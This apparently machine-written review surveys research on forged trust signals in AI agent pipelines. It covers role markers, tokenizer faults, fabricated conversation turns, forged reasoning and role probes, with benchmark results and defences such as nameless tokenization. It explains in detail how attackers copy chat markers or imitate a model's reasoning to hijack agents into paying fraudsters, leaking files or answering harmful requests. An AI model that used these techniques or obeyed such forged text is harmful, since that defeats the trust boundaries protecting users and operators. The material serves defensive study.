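# Forged trust signals in AI agent pipelines

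## How an agent pipeline marks who is speaking

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or moving money, and ordinary software carries them out. An agent pipeline links several such steps, in which models read data, call tools, hand work to each other and act. At every step the model works from text that comes partly from the company running the agent and partly from its user, but much of it may come from strangers whose emails or web pages the agent has fetched.

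A trust signal is any feature of the text in an agent pipeline from which a model, program or person infers who produced a passage or what it has authority to cause. Examples include a label marking a passage as the user's words, the sender's name on an email, and a line recording a manager's approval. Agents need these signals because the right response to a request can depend on who sent it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a request to transfer funds, which is routine from a manager but could be catastrophic from a stranger. An attacker who can make a stranger's request look like the manager's does not need to break into any system.

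A fictional furniture maker, for example, pays its suppliers through three agents. The mail agent reads suppliers' emails and picks out the invoices. The review agent compares each invoice with the company's orders and records an approval or a refusal. The payment agent reads the approvals and instructs the bank.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request and its own standing instructions into a prompt. Software converts this text into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. The model produces more tokens, which the software converts back into text. This text is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when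 the model writes a message to the user.

For the mail agent, the instruction might be a clerk's request to enter this week's invoices. The model generates a request for a mailbox search, and the program runs it and sends back the emails as a tool result, which is the data a tool returns. The model then selects its next action with those emails in its input.

Text that enters the prompt also stays there. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old one, unchanged, so a stranger's email read at the second step is still present at the twentieth. When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Bolin explains that in an early version, the model wrote a summary and Codex used it as the new starting point. Such a summary could repeat an email's claims without the label that had marked them as coming from an email.

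The context is everything the model reads before its next output. The model receives it as one continuous stream of tokens, in which company rules, the clerk's request, fetched emails and the model's own earlier reasoning follow one another. Conventional software keeps code apart from data, but Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that no enforced boundary separates the two in an agent's context.

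### Roles, chat templates and rank

The context has role labels in place of a boundary. A role is the speaker category the application assigns to a stretch of text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. In its October 2025 edition, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's own output, and tool messages come from programs. Models that reason at length before answering have another role for that reasoning.

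A chat template is the fixed format that turns this list into a single sequence. It marks where each role's text begins or ends with a delimiter called a role marker, usually made of reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries set aside for structure. Templates differ between models. *Chat Template Description*, part of the documentation for the model-training toolkit XTuner, contrasts the conventional template, which has system, user and assistant roles, with the one for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which adds a developer role.

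The application, not the model, sets a message's role. A role marker therefore shows where the application put a text, which is weaker evidence of who wrote it than it seems. Codex puts a description of the current working directory in a message with the user role, though no user typed it. Developers who use OpenAI's API can submit assistant messages that no model wrote. Both are ordinary engineering practices that involve no attacker.

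*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) also ranks roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, tool. The original 2024 proposal had three levels, and OpenAI later added the developer between system and user. To resolve conflicts, *IH-Challenge* starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and works down from the highest role. The instructions of role *i* define a set Cᵢ of acceptable responses. If Cᵢ overlaps with the remaining set Bᵢ₋₁, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. Otherwise, the model ignores that role's instructions and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

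Suppose the furniture maker's developer message restricts payments to accounts on an approved list, and a clerk asks the payment agent to pay today's invoices. Together, these instructions allow the agent to pay only those of today's invoices that go to listed accounts. An instruction in a tool result to pay an unlisted account falls outside what they allow, so the agent should ignore it.

Read literally, the rule has the agent follow an instruction in an email if it contradicts no higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is stricter. It gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, and treats any instructions inside them as information unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document for the Claude models, takes the same approach to tool results, search results and shared documents. The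 stricter rule seems right for payments, since a fraudster can easily think of a request that no standing rule forbids.

But the agent cannot disregard what it fetches. A coding agent has to follow the setup notes in a project's files, and the mail agent's job is to act on what suppliers write. Some delegation is unavoidable, and the *Model Spec* leaves its extent to context and judgment. These documents also describe intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the specification a target and states that production models do not yet fully match it.

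Handovers between agents complicate the ranking further. When one Claude model directs others, Anthropic gives it the authority of an operator (the business deploying Claude) or a user over its subagents, and treats whatever they send back only as information. The furniture maker has no directing agent, so its developers must choose whether the payment agent receives the review agent's message in the user role, with a user's authority, or as a tool result. If they choose a tool result, a standing instruction has to define what an approval permits.

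### What a trust signal can answer

People use trust signals to answer four questions, often without noticing which one they are asking: who wrote a message, whether it is unaltered, whether it is true, and whether it permits a given action. Authentication covers the first two, and the fourth is called authorization.

When the furniture maker's timber supplier emails to announce a new bank account, the mail service may identify the supplier's mailbox correctly and the text may arrive unaltered. The account number can still be wrong because a clerk at the supplier mistyped it. A digital signature would help show who wrote the email and whether anyone altered it, but somebody would still have to check the number itself, for instance by telephoning the supplier on a number already on file. Even if the account number is correct, the payment also needs an order and an approval.

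How much authentication a message needs depends on the request it contains. When unverified text in a user's turn is presented as coming from the operator, Anthropic wants Claude to give it only user-level trust. If the text is a request for more caution, Claude can comply without verifying it, because it would do the same for the user.

The furniture maker's pipeline relies on a trust signal at each of the following points.

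| Point in the pipeline | Trust signal | What the reader infers | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent starts work | System and developer role markers | These are the standing rules | Who wrote it; what it permits |
| The clerk makes a request | User role marker | An employee wants this done | Who wrote it; what it permits |
| The mailbox tool returns emails | Markers around the tool result | This is fetched material, and it ends here | Who wrote it |
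| The mail agent reads one email | Sender field and field boundaries | The timber supplier wrote this body | Who wrote it |
| The mail agent passes on an invoice | Name of the sending agent | These figures come from the mail agent and match the email | Who wrote it; whether it is unaltered |
| The review agent looks up the order | Order and supplier numbers | The goods and the price are real | Whether it is true |
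| The review agent consults its own history | Record of earlier tool calls | The comparison has already taken place | Who wrote it; whether it is true |
| A manager confirms a large invoice | Summary on the screen | The payment shown is the one that will follow | Whether it is unaltered |
| The payment agent reads the approval | Status, approver's name, invoice number | Somebody entitled to approve this payment did so | What it permits |
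| The bank receives the order | The company's credentials | The company wants this payment | Who wrote it; what it permits |

The fourth row mixes trustworthy and untrustworthy material. Choi and colleagues also use an email as their example. The mail service generates the sender field and the message number, while the stranger who wrote the email controls the subject and the body. All of it reaches the model in the same tool result, separated only by punctuation and field names.

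### Two attackers, and the difference between forging and asking

In most of the research, the attacker is an outsider who can write content that the agent will later read. Choi and colleagues assume that the agents, the tools and the services behind them are trustworthy and work correctly, that the attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, and that the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives its data. For the furniture maker, this attacker is anyone who can email the accounts address. Placing text in such content so that the agent acts against its user's intent is usually called indirect prompt injection.

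A second kind of attacker controls a component of the pipeline or holds its key. Someone who has taken over the server that runs the review agent can issue real approvals, so any check on who issued them will pass. Defences against the outsider may therefore do nothing against this attacker, and a claim that a method "stops forged approvals" means little until the reader knows which attacker the method was designed to stop.

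Some cases fall between the two. A thief with the password to the timber supplier's mailbox is an outsider to the furniture maker, but the sender field on the thief's emails is correct. In a related case from the *Model Spec*, a user tells the agent to follow the procedures on a company wiki page that an adversary has altered. The adversary only wrote the content, and the user's instruction gave it authority.

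Attackers also differ in whether they forge a signal. If a supplier writes, under its own name, that the agent should pay an extra invoice at once, the instruction may be malicious, but it forges no signal. An attacker forges a signal by making part of the email look like something else, such as a new request from the clerk or a second email from a trusted sender.

Choi and colleagues give a formal version of a neighbouring distinction. In simplified notation, let I stand for the instructions, T for trusted data, U for data that strangers can influence and A for the attacker's text. The attacker always places A inside U. In instruction injection, the model responds almost as if A had been among the instructions:

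LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

In what they call agent data injection, it responds almost as if A had been trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The second is forgery by definition. The first may be forgery or an open request that the model wrongly obeys. Ye and colleagues would put less weight on whether the command is forged or open, because on their account a bare command can sound like a user without claiming to come from one. The formal distinction matters to defenders because a model that ignores every command found in an email is still exposed if it carries out the clerk's own request with a false account number.

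### How AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents

Much of the measurement in this field rests on two test suites from 2024. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 test cases. Each request needs a tool that fetches material strangers can edit, such as product reviews. The agent doesn't do the fetching. It receives a prepared tool result, as if it had already made the right call, with the attacker's instruction in the editable field. The test measures what the agent does next. Thirty of the attacker instructions cause direct harm, and succeed if the agent calls the harmful tool once. The other 32 are for stealing data, and succeed if the agent retrieves the data, through a tool response simulated by GPT-4, and then sends it to the attacker. In the basic setting the instruction appears alone, so it is mostly an open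 request. An "enhanced" setting puts one fixed, emphatic sentence before it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on complete tasks in four simulated workplaces (an office suite, the chat service Slack, travel booking and online banking), whose emails, files and balances change as the agent acts. A user task is a legitimate request, and an injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace (40 × 6 for the office suite, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking), which makes 629 security cases from 97 user tasks. The attacker's text appears where a third party could realistically have put it and the agent will come across it.

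Fixed code then checks the workplace before and after the run to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. The suite has grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. Both suites model an outside attacker, and neither was designed around a chain like the furniture maker's, where one agent's approval triggers another agent's payment.

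Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, and readers need to check its denominator. Zhan and colleagues mainly report success among valid outputs, excluding runs in which the agent's output was unusable. If, for example, 40 of 100 runs are valid and 10 attacks succeed, the rate is 25 percent of valid runs but 10 percent of all runs. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a case as broken if any of several attacks works, which better represents an attacker who can choose the best method for each case.

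Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly. AgentDojo measures it once without an attack and once under attack, where the agent must finish the user's task with no harmful side effects. A low attack success rate means little without these figures. A payment agent that refuses every invoice never pays a fraudulent one, but it never pays a legitimate one either. A weak model can also look secure because it accepts the attacker's instruction but fails to carry it out. Utility under attack also captures cases the attack success rate misses, where the agent ignores the attacker's goal but loses track of the user's request. InjecAgent starts after the agent has fetched the attacker's text, stops at the harmful call, and does not measure whether the agent finishes the user's task, so its attack success rates need to be read with a utility figure from another test.

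## Copied role markers and fake conversation turns

Suppose a stranger wants the furniture maker's mail agent to mistake part of an email for a new request from the clerk. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its chat template, so the stranger can type into the email the same characters that the template places before a user's message. The software that turns text into tokens may convert those characters into the genuine reserved token, which is called a reserved-token forgery. The model then receives exactly the marker that would precede the clerk's words. If the software converts the characters into ordinary text instead, the model may still treat them as a marker because they resemble one, which is called a look-alike forgery.

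Reserved-token and look-alike forgeries appear the same in the email and the logs. A reserved-token forgery is a software fault that programmers can remove completely, but a look-alike forgery depends on how the model interprets ordinary text, so no change to the tokenizer can rule it out.

### How typed characters become a genuine marker

After the chat template writes a conversation out as one string, the tokenizer converts that string into tokens. It first searches the string for entries in a table of added tokens, which includes the role markers, and replaces each match with that token's number. It then splits the remaining text into common pieces, called subwords, and replaces each with a number.

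The fault lies in the tokenizer's table search, which covers the whole string after the template's markers and the stranger's email have been joined. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the Qwen3 models, for example, one twelve-character marker can become either a single reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both versions convert back into the same twelve characters, so a log of the text cannot reveal the difference.

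Reserved tokens are supposed to prevent this. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, describe the intended design, in which only the template can produce a reserved token and a typed copy becomes plain text. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the requirement formally. Let C be the set of reserved tokens that the template uses, and E(t) the tokens that the software produces from a text t. The software is safe if

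E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker could write.

If untrusted text contains the exact characters of a role marker, a standard tokenizer converts them into the real marker token. Programmers can guarantee that their software never does this, without predicting what attackers will write. They can't guarantee that the model will ignore look-alikes, because whether a passage resembles a turn boundary depends on what the model has learned.

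### How common the fault is

Yang and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template, a tokenizer that loaded normally and at least one control token (a reserved token that the template uses). All 256 tokenizers converted a typed marker into the reserved token when called directly, and 99.6 percent did so when called through the template, which is how serving software calls them.

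Developers usually recommend a tokenizer setting that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. With this setting on, 56.6 percent of the tokenizers remained open to forgery. The setting covers only tokens that the model's publisher registered as special, and 56.2 percent of the models have at least one control token registered as non-special. The setting failed on 84.7 percent of the 59 Qwen tokenizers but on none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

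The setting most often misses the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. This gap matters because agents read text from strangers in tool results. Zhan, Song and colleagues found the same gap in a separate census of 400 chat models. These models share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, and the setting missed such markers in 33 of them, which 255 of the models use. The researchers also confirmed that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, passed markers typed in a tool result to the model as reserved tokens.

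Both censuses cover models that a company downloads and runs itself. Some hosted services reject reserved strings in user content, and customers usually cannot inspect how a service converts their text. The furniture maker can check for the fault and repair it if it runs an open-weight model on its own server, but it depends on the provider if it rents a closed model.

### An exact repair and its cost

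Yang and colleagues propose a fix that processes the template's markers separately from all other text. Their software first fills in the template with placeholders where the messages will go. Any marker in the result must have come from the template, so the software converts it directly into its reserved token. All other text, including every message, goes through a copy of the tokenizer with an empty table of added tokens. The reserved tokens still exist, but no typed characters can produce them, which is why the method is called "nameless tokenization". A marker typed in an email reaches the model as ordinary text with every character intact, and the model needs no retraining.

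As a check, the researchers generated 16,415 variations on real markers by changing capitals, spacing and character encodings. Without a defence, 27.3 percent of them put a reserved token into the model's input. The recommended setting reduced this to 5.1 percent, and nameless tokenization reduced it to zero, as its design implies. However, an empty table is not enough for every tokenizer. Kimi-K2 keeps five tool markers in its ordinary vocabulary, so Zhan, Song and colleagues added a rule to their similar encoder that stops the subword step from producing them.

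The repair has almost no effect on normal use. On prompts without an attack, it produced the same tokens as the standard method. Average accuracy across five models was 88.9 percent with the repair and 89.1 percent without it, a difference that Yang and colleagues attribute to random variation in one model. The encoder from Zhan, Song and colleagues likewise changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo.

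Filters that delete or replace markers also block reserved-token forgery, but they damage the content. Yang and colleagues gave the models 200 tasks about text that contained markers, such as copying a passage exactly or counting the markers in it. The models completed 2.2 percent of the tasks when a filter deleted the markers, 23.0 percent when a placeholder replaced them, and 59.9 percent with nameless tokenization. With no defence, they completed 8.5 percent, partly because copying a reserved marker can require a model to produce the token that ends its own turn. Supplier invoices seldom contain such text, but a coding agent could easily encounter it in documentation or log files.

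### ChatInject and fabricated dialogue

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested how much forged role markers help an attacker when an agent reads a poisoned tool result. It compared four versions of the attack. The baseline was a plain-text command with an emphatic opening sentence. The second put the same words inside the target model's own system and user markers. The other two used a fabricated conversation, once in plain text and once with role markers. GPT-4.1 wrote these conversations, each seven turns long, so that an imaginary assistant had already agreed to the attacker's request.

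Across six open-weight models, adding role markers to the plain command raised average attack success from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo and from 15.13 to 45.90 percent on InjecAgent. The AgentDojo tests covered Slack, travel and banking.

| Model | InjecAgent: plain command | With markers | Dialogue with markers | AgentDojo: plain command | With markers | Dialogue with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
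| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 65.9% | 17.5% | 54.8% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 16.9% | 0.3% | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 88.3% | 1.0% | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 71.5% | 0.3% | 20.3% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 61.0% | 5.9% | 29.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 10.4% | 6.1% | 19.3% | 24.7% |

The averages combine very different results for individual models. Markers made almost no difference to Grok-2 on InjecAgent, but they raised the share of attacks that GLM-4.5 followed from zero to more than half. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template gives an attacker less to imitate because it separates roles only lightly. Llama-4's low attack success rates on AgentDojo are weak evidence of resistance, because the model completed only 22.8 percent of the legitimate tasks even without an attack.

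Fabricated dialogue worked mainly when combined with copied role markers. Across both benchmarks, it succeeded 13.8 percent of the time as plain text and 45.6 percent with markers. On InjecAgent, the combination averaged 52.33 percent. But on Kimi-K2, it did worse than the simpler marked command in both benchmarks, so a longer forged history is not always more effective.

The attacks also disrupted the user's legitimate tasks. Qwen3-235B completed 80.7 percent of those tasks in AgentDojo without an attack, 50.9 percent with the plain command in its input and 28.3 percent with the marked command. Even if the forgery failed, the furniture maker's invoices could go unpaid.

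Chang and colleagues then tried open-weight models' markers on three closed models: GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Qwen-3's markers raised the average attack success rate from 4.4 to 29.6 percent on InjecAgent and from 7.6 to 23.5 percent on AgentDojo. The transfer was uneven, and on AgentDojo most of the borrowed markers worked less well against Gemini-2.5-Pro than the plain command did. A closed model's tokenizer is unlikely to have reserved tokens for every other model's markers, so much of this transfer was probably look-alike forgery.

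Adding warnings to the prompt or repeating the user's request did little to stop the attacks. Two detectors lowered the success rates, but they discarded the whole tool result whenever they flagged something, so the agents could not finish many legitimate tasks. Slightly altered markers, which a filter for exact matches would miss, still succeeded more often than the plain command on all three models tested.

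### Same characters, different tokens

*ChatInject* could not separate the effect of the reserved tokens from that of the text's appearance, because it used hosted services, where outsiders cannot see which tokens the model receives. In one test, replacing the markers' letters with similar-looking characters cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-235B from 54.8 to 17.5 percent, the same as for the plain command, but this changed both the characters and the tokens.

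Zhan, Song and colleagues kept the characters fixed. They ran four open-weight models on their own servers and took 400 cases of each InjecAgent attack type. In the "split" condition, the forged markers reached the model as ordinary tokens. This makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might affect the model by itself. The researchers therefore compared it with a "matched" condition that kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of tokens by dividing ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result. With ASR standing for attack success rate, the value of the reserved tokens to the attacker is

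Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split).

| Model | Direct harm, reserved tokens (matched) | Direct harm, ordinary tokens (split) | Δ, direct harm | Δ, data stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 points | 50.2 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 points | 65.5 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 points | 39.3 points |

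On three of the four models, the reserved tokens accounted for most of the attack's success. Qwen3-8B was the exception because it can detect the fake turn from its text by reasoning. When the researchers switched off its reasoning, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8 percent and the direct-harm gap widened to 49.8 points. The gap also appeared in AgentDojo's longer tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

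In a further test, the researchers traced the effect to the marker's vector, the list of numbers the model uses to represent a token. They replaced the vector at each marker position with that of an unrelated reserved token and changed nothing else. The attack still succeeded in 96.1 percent of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98.2 percent originally. When they instead used the average of the ordinary tokens' vectors, success fell to 58.4 percent.

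They attribute this to later training, where a model sees reserved markers only at genuine turn boundaries and so learns to treat these vectors as a sign that a new turn has begun. Comparisons of three models support this explanation. Each favoured the reserved marker more strongly after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

An earlier study, *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion, that the tag-like form of the text was what mattered. When Deng, Xiao and colleagues split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. But they had selected cases in which the attack already worked, and the probability was so close to its maximum that it could hardly register a change. Zhan, Song and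 colleagues found nearly the same shift when they used this measure, yet the same split reduced actual attack success on Qwen3-8B by 54 points. Their account is more convincing because it explains both results.

### How much the repair helps

Results from Yang and colleagues at first seem to contradict these large gaps. In their tests, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9 percent of the time with a standard tokenizer and 92.8 percent with nameless tokenization, while the same instruction with no marker succeeded 62.4 percent of the time. The marker's appearance therefore added 30.4 percentage points to the success rate, and the reserved token added only 7.1.

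The two studies tested different situations. Yang and colleagues placed the attack in a user message and asked only for a particular string, so the models were unlikely to refuse. When they added a sentence telling the model to treat the user message as data, plain commands almost stopped working on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, but forged turns still succeeded 98.3 and 99.0 percent of the time. Nameless tokenization cut those rates to 50.0 and 23.3 percent. Reserved tokens seem to matter most when a model would otherwise treat the passage as untrusted, which is usually the case for an agent reading a tool result. The added sentence did not help every model, and GPT-OSS-20B obeyed nearly every attack with or without the repair.

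The repair can make one kind of attack stronger. The average success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9 to 68.0 percent, because the marker's text then stayed inside the user's turn, where the models were more likely to obey it. The success rate of forged tool results fell from 33.1 to 7.4 percent, but only two of the five models had a tool role to forge, and nearly all of the improvement came from one of them.

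Attackers can also adapt to the repair by switching to look-alike markers. Zhan, Song and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows about the repair and searches for other spellings that the model might accept. On direct-harm cases, the best spelling for each model brought the attacker's success rate within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without any defence. The repair is still worth installing because it adds almost no overhead and defeats attackers who only copy the public markers.

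### Why web-style escaping is not enough

Web developers have long faced a similar problem when a visitor's comment contains code that the browser would run. They solve it by escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with harmless codes. Handlebars, a widely used tool for filling in templates, does this by default. Developers also use Handlebars to build prompts, and it is the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel.

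*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested which role markers survive HTML escaping. Escaping rewrites angle brackets, so it broke every marker in the three formats built from them. It doesn't change colons or hash signs, so every marker in the two formats that use those survived. A sixth format mixes angle and square brackets, and a third of its markers survived. The protection therefore depends on whether a model's role markers use characters that are special in HTML.

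Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models. On GPT-4o mini, escaping reduced the success rate of one angle-bracket format from 56 to 12 percent, but a colon-based format succeeded every time with or without escaping. GPT-3.5 Turbo often followed the injected instruction even without a marker, so escaping lowered the overall attack success rate on that model only from 97 to 91 percent. No attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, with or without escaping. The study used only 16 scenarios, so the figures for single formats are uncertain. All the markers reached the models as ordinary text, and Rashidi expects escaping to make a bigger difference on servers that convert typed markers into reserved tokens.

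### Tests on newer models

The models in *ChatInject* date from 2025 or earlier, and most have successors. In early 2026, Deng and colleagues tested seven closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. An automated search for effective marker formats averaged a 79.76 percent success rate on AgentDojo, compared with 38.46 percent for *ChatInject*. They also tested 942 commercial agents and found 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that a fabricated history worked on GPT-5 in one coding task after several other forgeries failed.

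Edelman and colleagues tested still newer models in October 2026. Their attack combined imitation markers, which were not reserved tokens, with text written like a user's request. Models refuse some harmful requests even from real users, so the researchers also had the user make each request directly. The ratio of the two success rates shows how nearly a model treated the forgery as a genuine user message. These are the results for AgentDojo's office tasks:

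| Model | Ratio | Request forged in a tool result | Same request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

In a simpler test with harmless requests, the forgery succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent. The attacker in these experiments could insert any text into a tool result, with no escaping or filtering, so a deployed agent with those protections might do better. Even so, look-alike forgery did not stop working with the 2025 models.

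A public competition produced much lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover every kind of injection and include participants' early failures. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to succeed. The rates therefore describe the average attempt, whereas Edelman and colleagues measured the effect of one well-made forgery.

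In the competition, fake markers were still among the three most successful strategies against both the GPT and the Claude models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked once on all the models, those using fake markers or fake user and assistant messages succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

Training has so far been only a partial defense. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitation markers and another to resist text that sounded like a different speaker. Each copy did well on new examples of the kind it was trained on. However, the copy trained on markers became no better at resisting misleading text, and the copy trained on text still failed when the attacker imitated Qwen's own markers.

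## How models infer the source of a text

Role markers are only one of the cues a model uses to infer who wrote a passage. Suppose a clerk at a furniture maker uses a mail agent, and a stranger's email asks for the company's supplier list to be forwarded. The email contains no copied role markers and no false name. If the agent complies, the model may have processed the request as though the clerk had made it, or it may have registered that the request came from an email and complied anyway.

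Role perception is the way a model internally sorts text into roles. It is accurate when, for example, the model identifies text from a tool result as a tool result. Giving each role the authority that the developers intended is a separate step. A model can recognize an attack without doing either. It may refuse an instruction in an email because it resembles attacks seen in training, and it might then also refuse a legitimate request from a clerk who used the same words.

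Developers need to know which of these has failed. If the model mistakes the email for the clerk's request, training it to put users above tool results will not help, because it already gives the email the user's rank. If the model relies on recognising attacks, an attacker can keep rewording the request until the model no longer recognises it. Ye and colleagues argue that both problems are common: models are unreliable at perceiving a text's source, and current models mostly resist attacks by recognising them. An agent that ignores the email behaves the same way whatever the reason, so Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal states.

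### How role probes work

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from these numbers.

To train a probe to identify roles, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and placed every passage in turn between system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool markers. The five copies had identical wording, so the probe could tell them apart only by the markers' effect on the hidden states. The training data excluded the hidden states of the markers themselves. User messages tend to look like questions, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations could score well just by detecting questions.

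For each token, the probe outputs a probability for each role. If hₜ is the hidden state at token t, then

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ).

Toolness and CoTness are the corresponding probabilities for the tool role and for the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought. A passage's score is the average over its tokens. The researchers used a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were absent from its training data. A high Userness score means that the hidden states resemble those of text between user markers, but not necessarily that the model will obey the passage.

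### When style and markers disagree

Ye and colleagues then measured the Userness of the human messages in 200 real conversations, once with the correct markers and once with the whole conversation between tool markers. If markers determined role perception, Userness would fall almost to zero in the second case.

| Model | Userness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
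|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool markers lowered the Userness of user-style text by 3 to 12 points, leaving it at 76 to 88 percent. The style of the text had a far larger effect than the markers. Text in the style of an assistant's answer was even harder to relabel. In one conversation about growing tomatoes, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85 percent CoTness with the correct markers, 83 percent with no markers and 85 percent when user markers enclosed everything.

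Position also affects which source a model infers. In another test on gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start of the context scored close to 100 percent for the system role, while a correctly marked system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5 percent. System prompts normally come first, so position is usually a reliable guide. Style is usually reliable as well, which may be why models learn to depend on it. An attacker can make style misleading by writing a tool result that reads like a user's message.

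### Forged reasoning

Forged reasoning is text in a user message or tool result that imitates the model's own reasoning. A model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without working them out again, so it may not scrutinize text that it mistakes for its own reasoning.

Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning on six OpenAI models from 2025, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied with at most 4 percent of the requests. With it, the three GPT-5 models complied with between 17 and 52 percent, and the other three with more than 80 percent.

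The researchers then had another language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the reasoning style. Average attack success fell from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries' CoTness fell from 79 to 29 percent. The original forgeries had scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68 percent, perhaps because they exaggerated its style.

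Forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded 60 percent of the time and those with plausible ones 63 percent, so persuasiveness seems to have mattered little here. This makes the rewriting experiment the paper's best evidence that style affects compliance, even though rewriting can also make an argument less persuasive.

In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to recognize the attack by distrusting text that resembles their own reasoning, rather than to perceive roles better. The models could then also distrust their genuine reasoning, which is useful only if they can build on it. Models do not seem to be good at distinguishing forged reasoning from genuine reasoning. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites two studies in which researchers altered a model's reasoning and then asked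 the model whether anyone had changed it. Both studies found only modest detection rates.

### Userness and attack success in 1,000 trials

To test ordinary injections, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a command to send the file to an outside server. The researchers wrote 212 templates to put around the same command. Some identified the speaker in plain words, others imitated the chat markers of other models, as in *ChatInject*, and some were meaningless filler.

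The researchers measured Userness only on the command's tokens, so a template could affect the score only by changing how the model processed those tokens. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24 percent of all templates but 100 percent of the top 5 percent for Userness. A statement about who is speaking, which anyone can type, had moved the command towards the user role.
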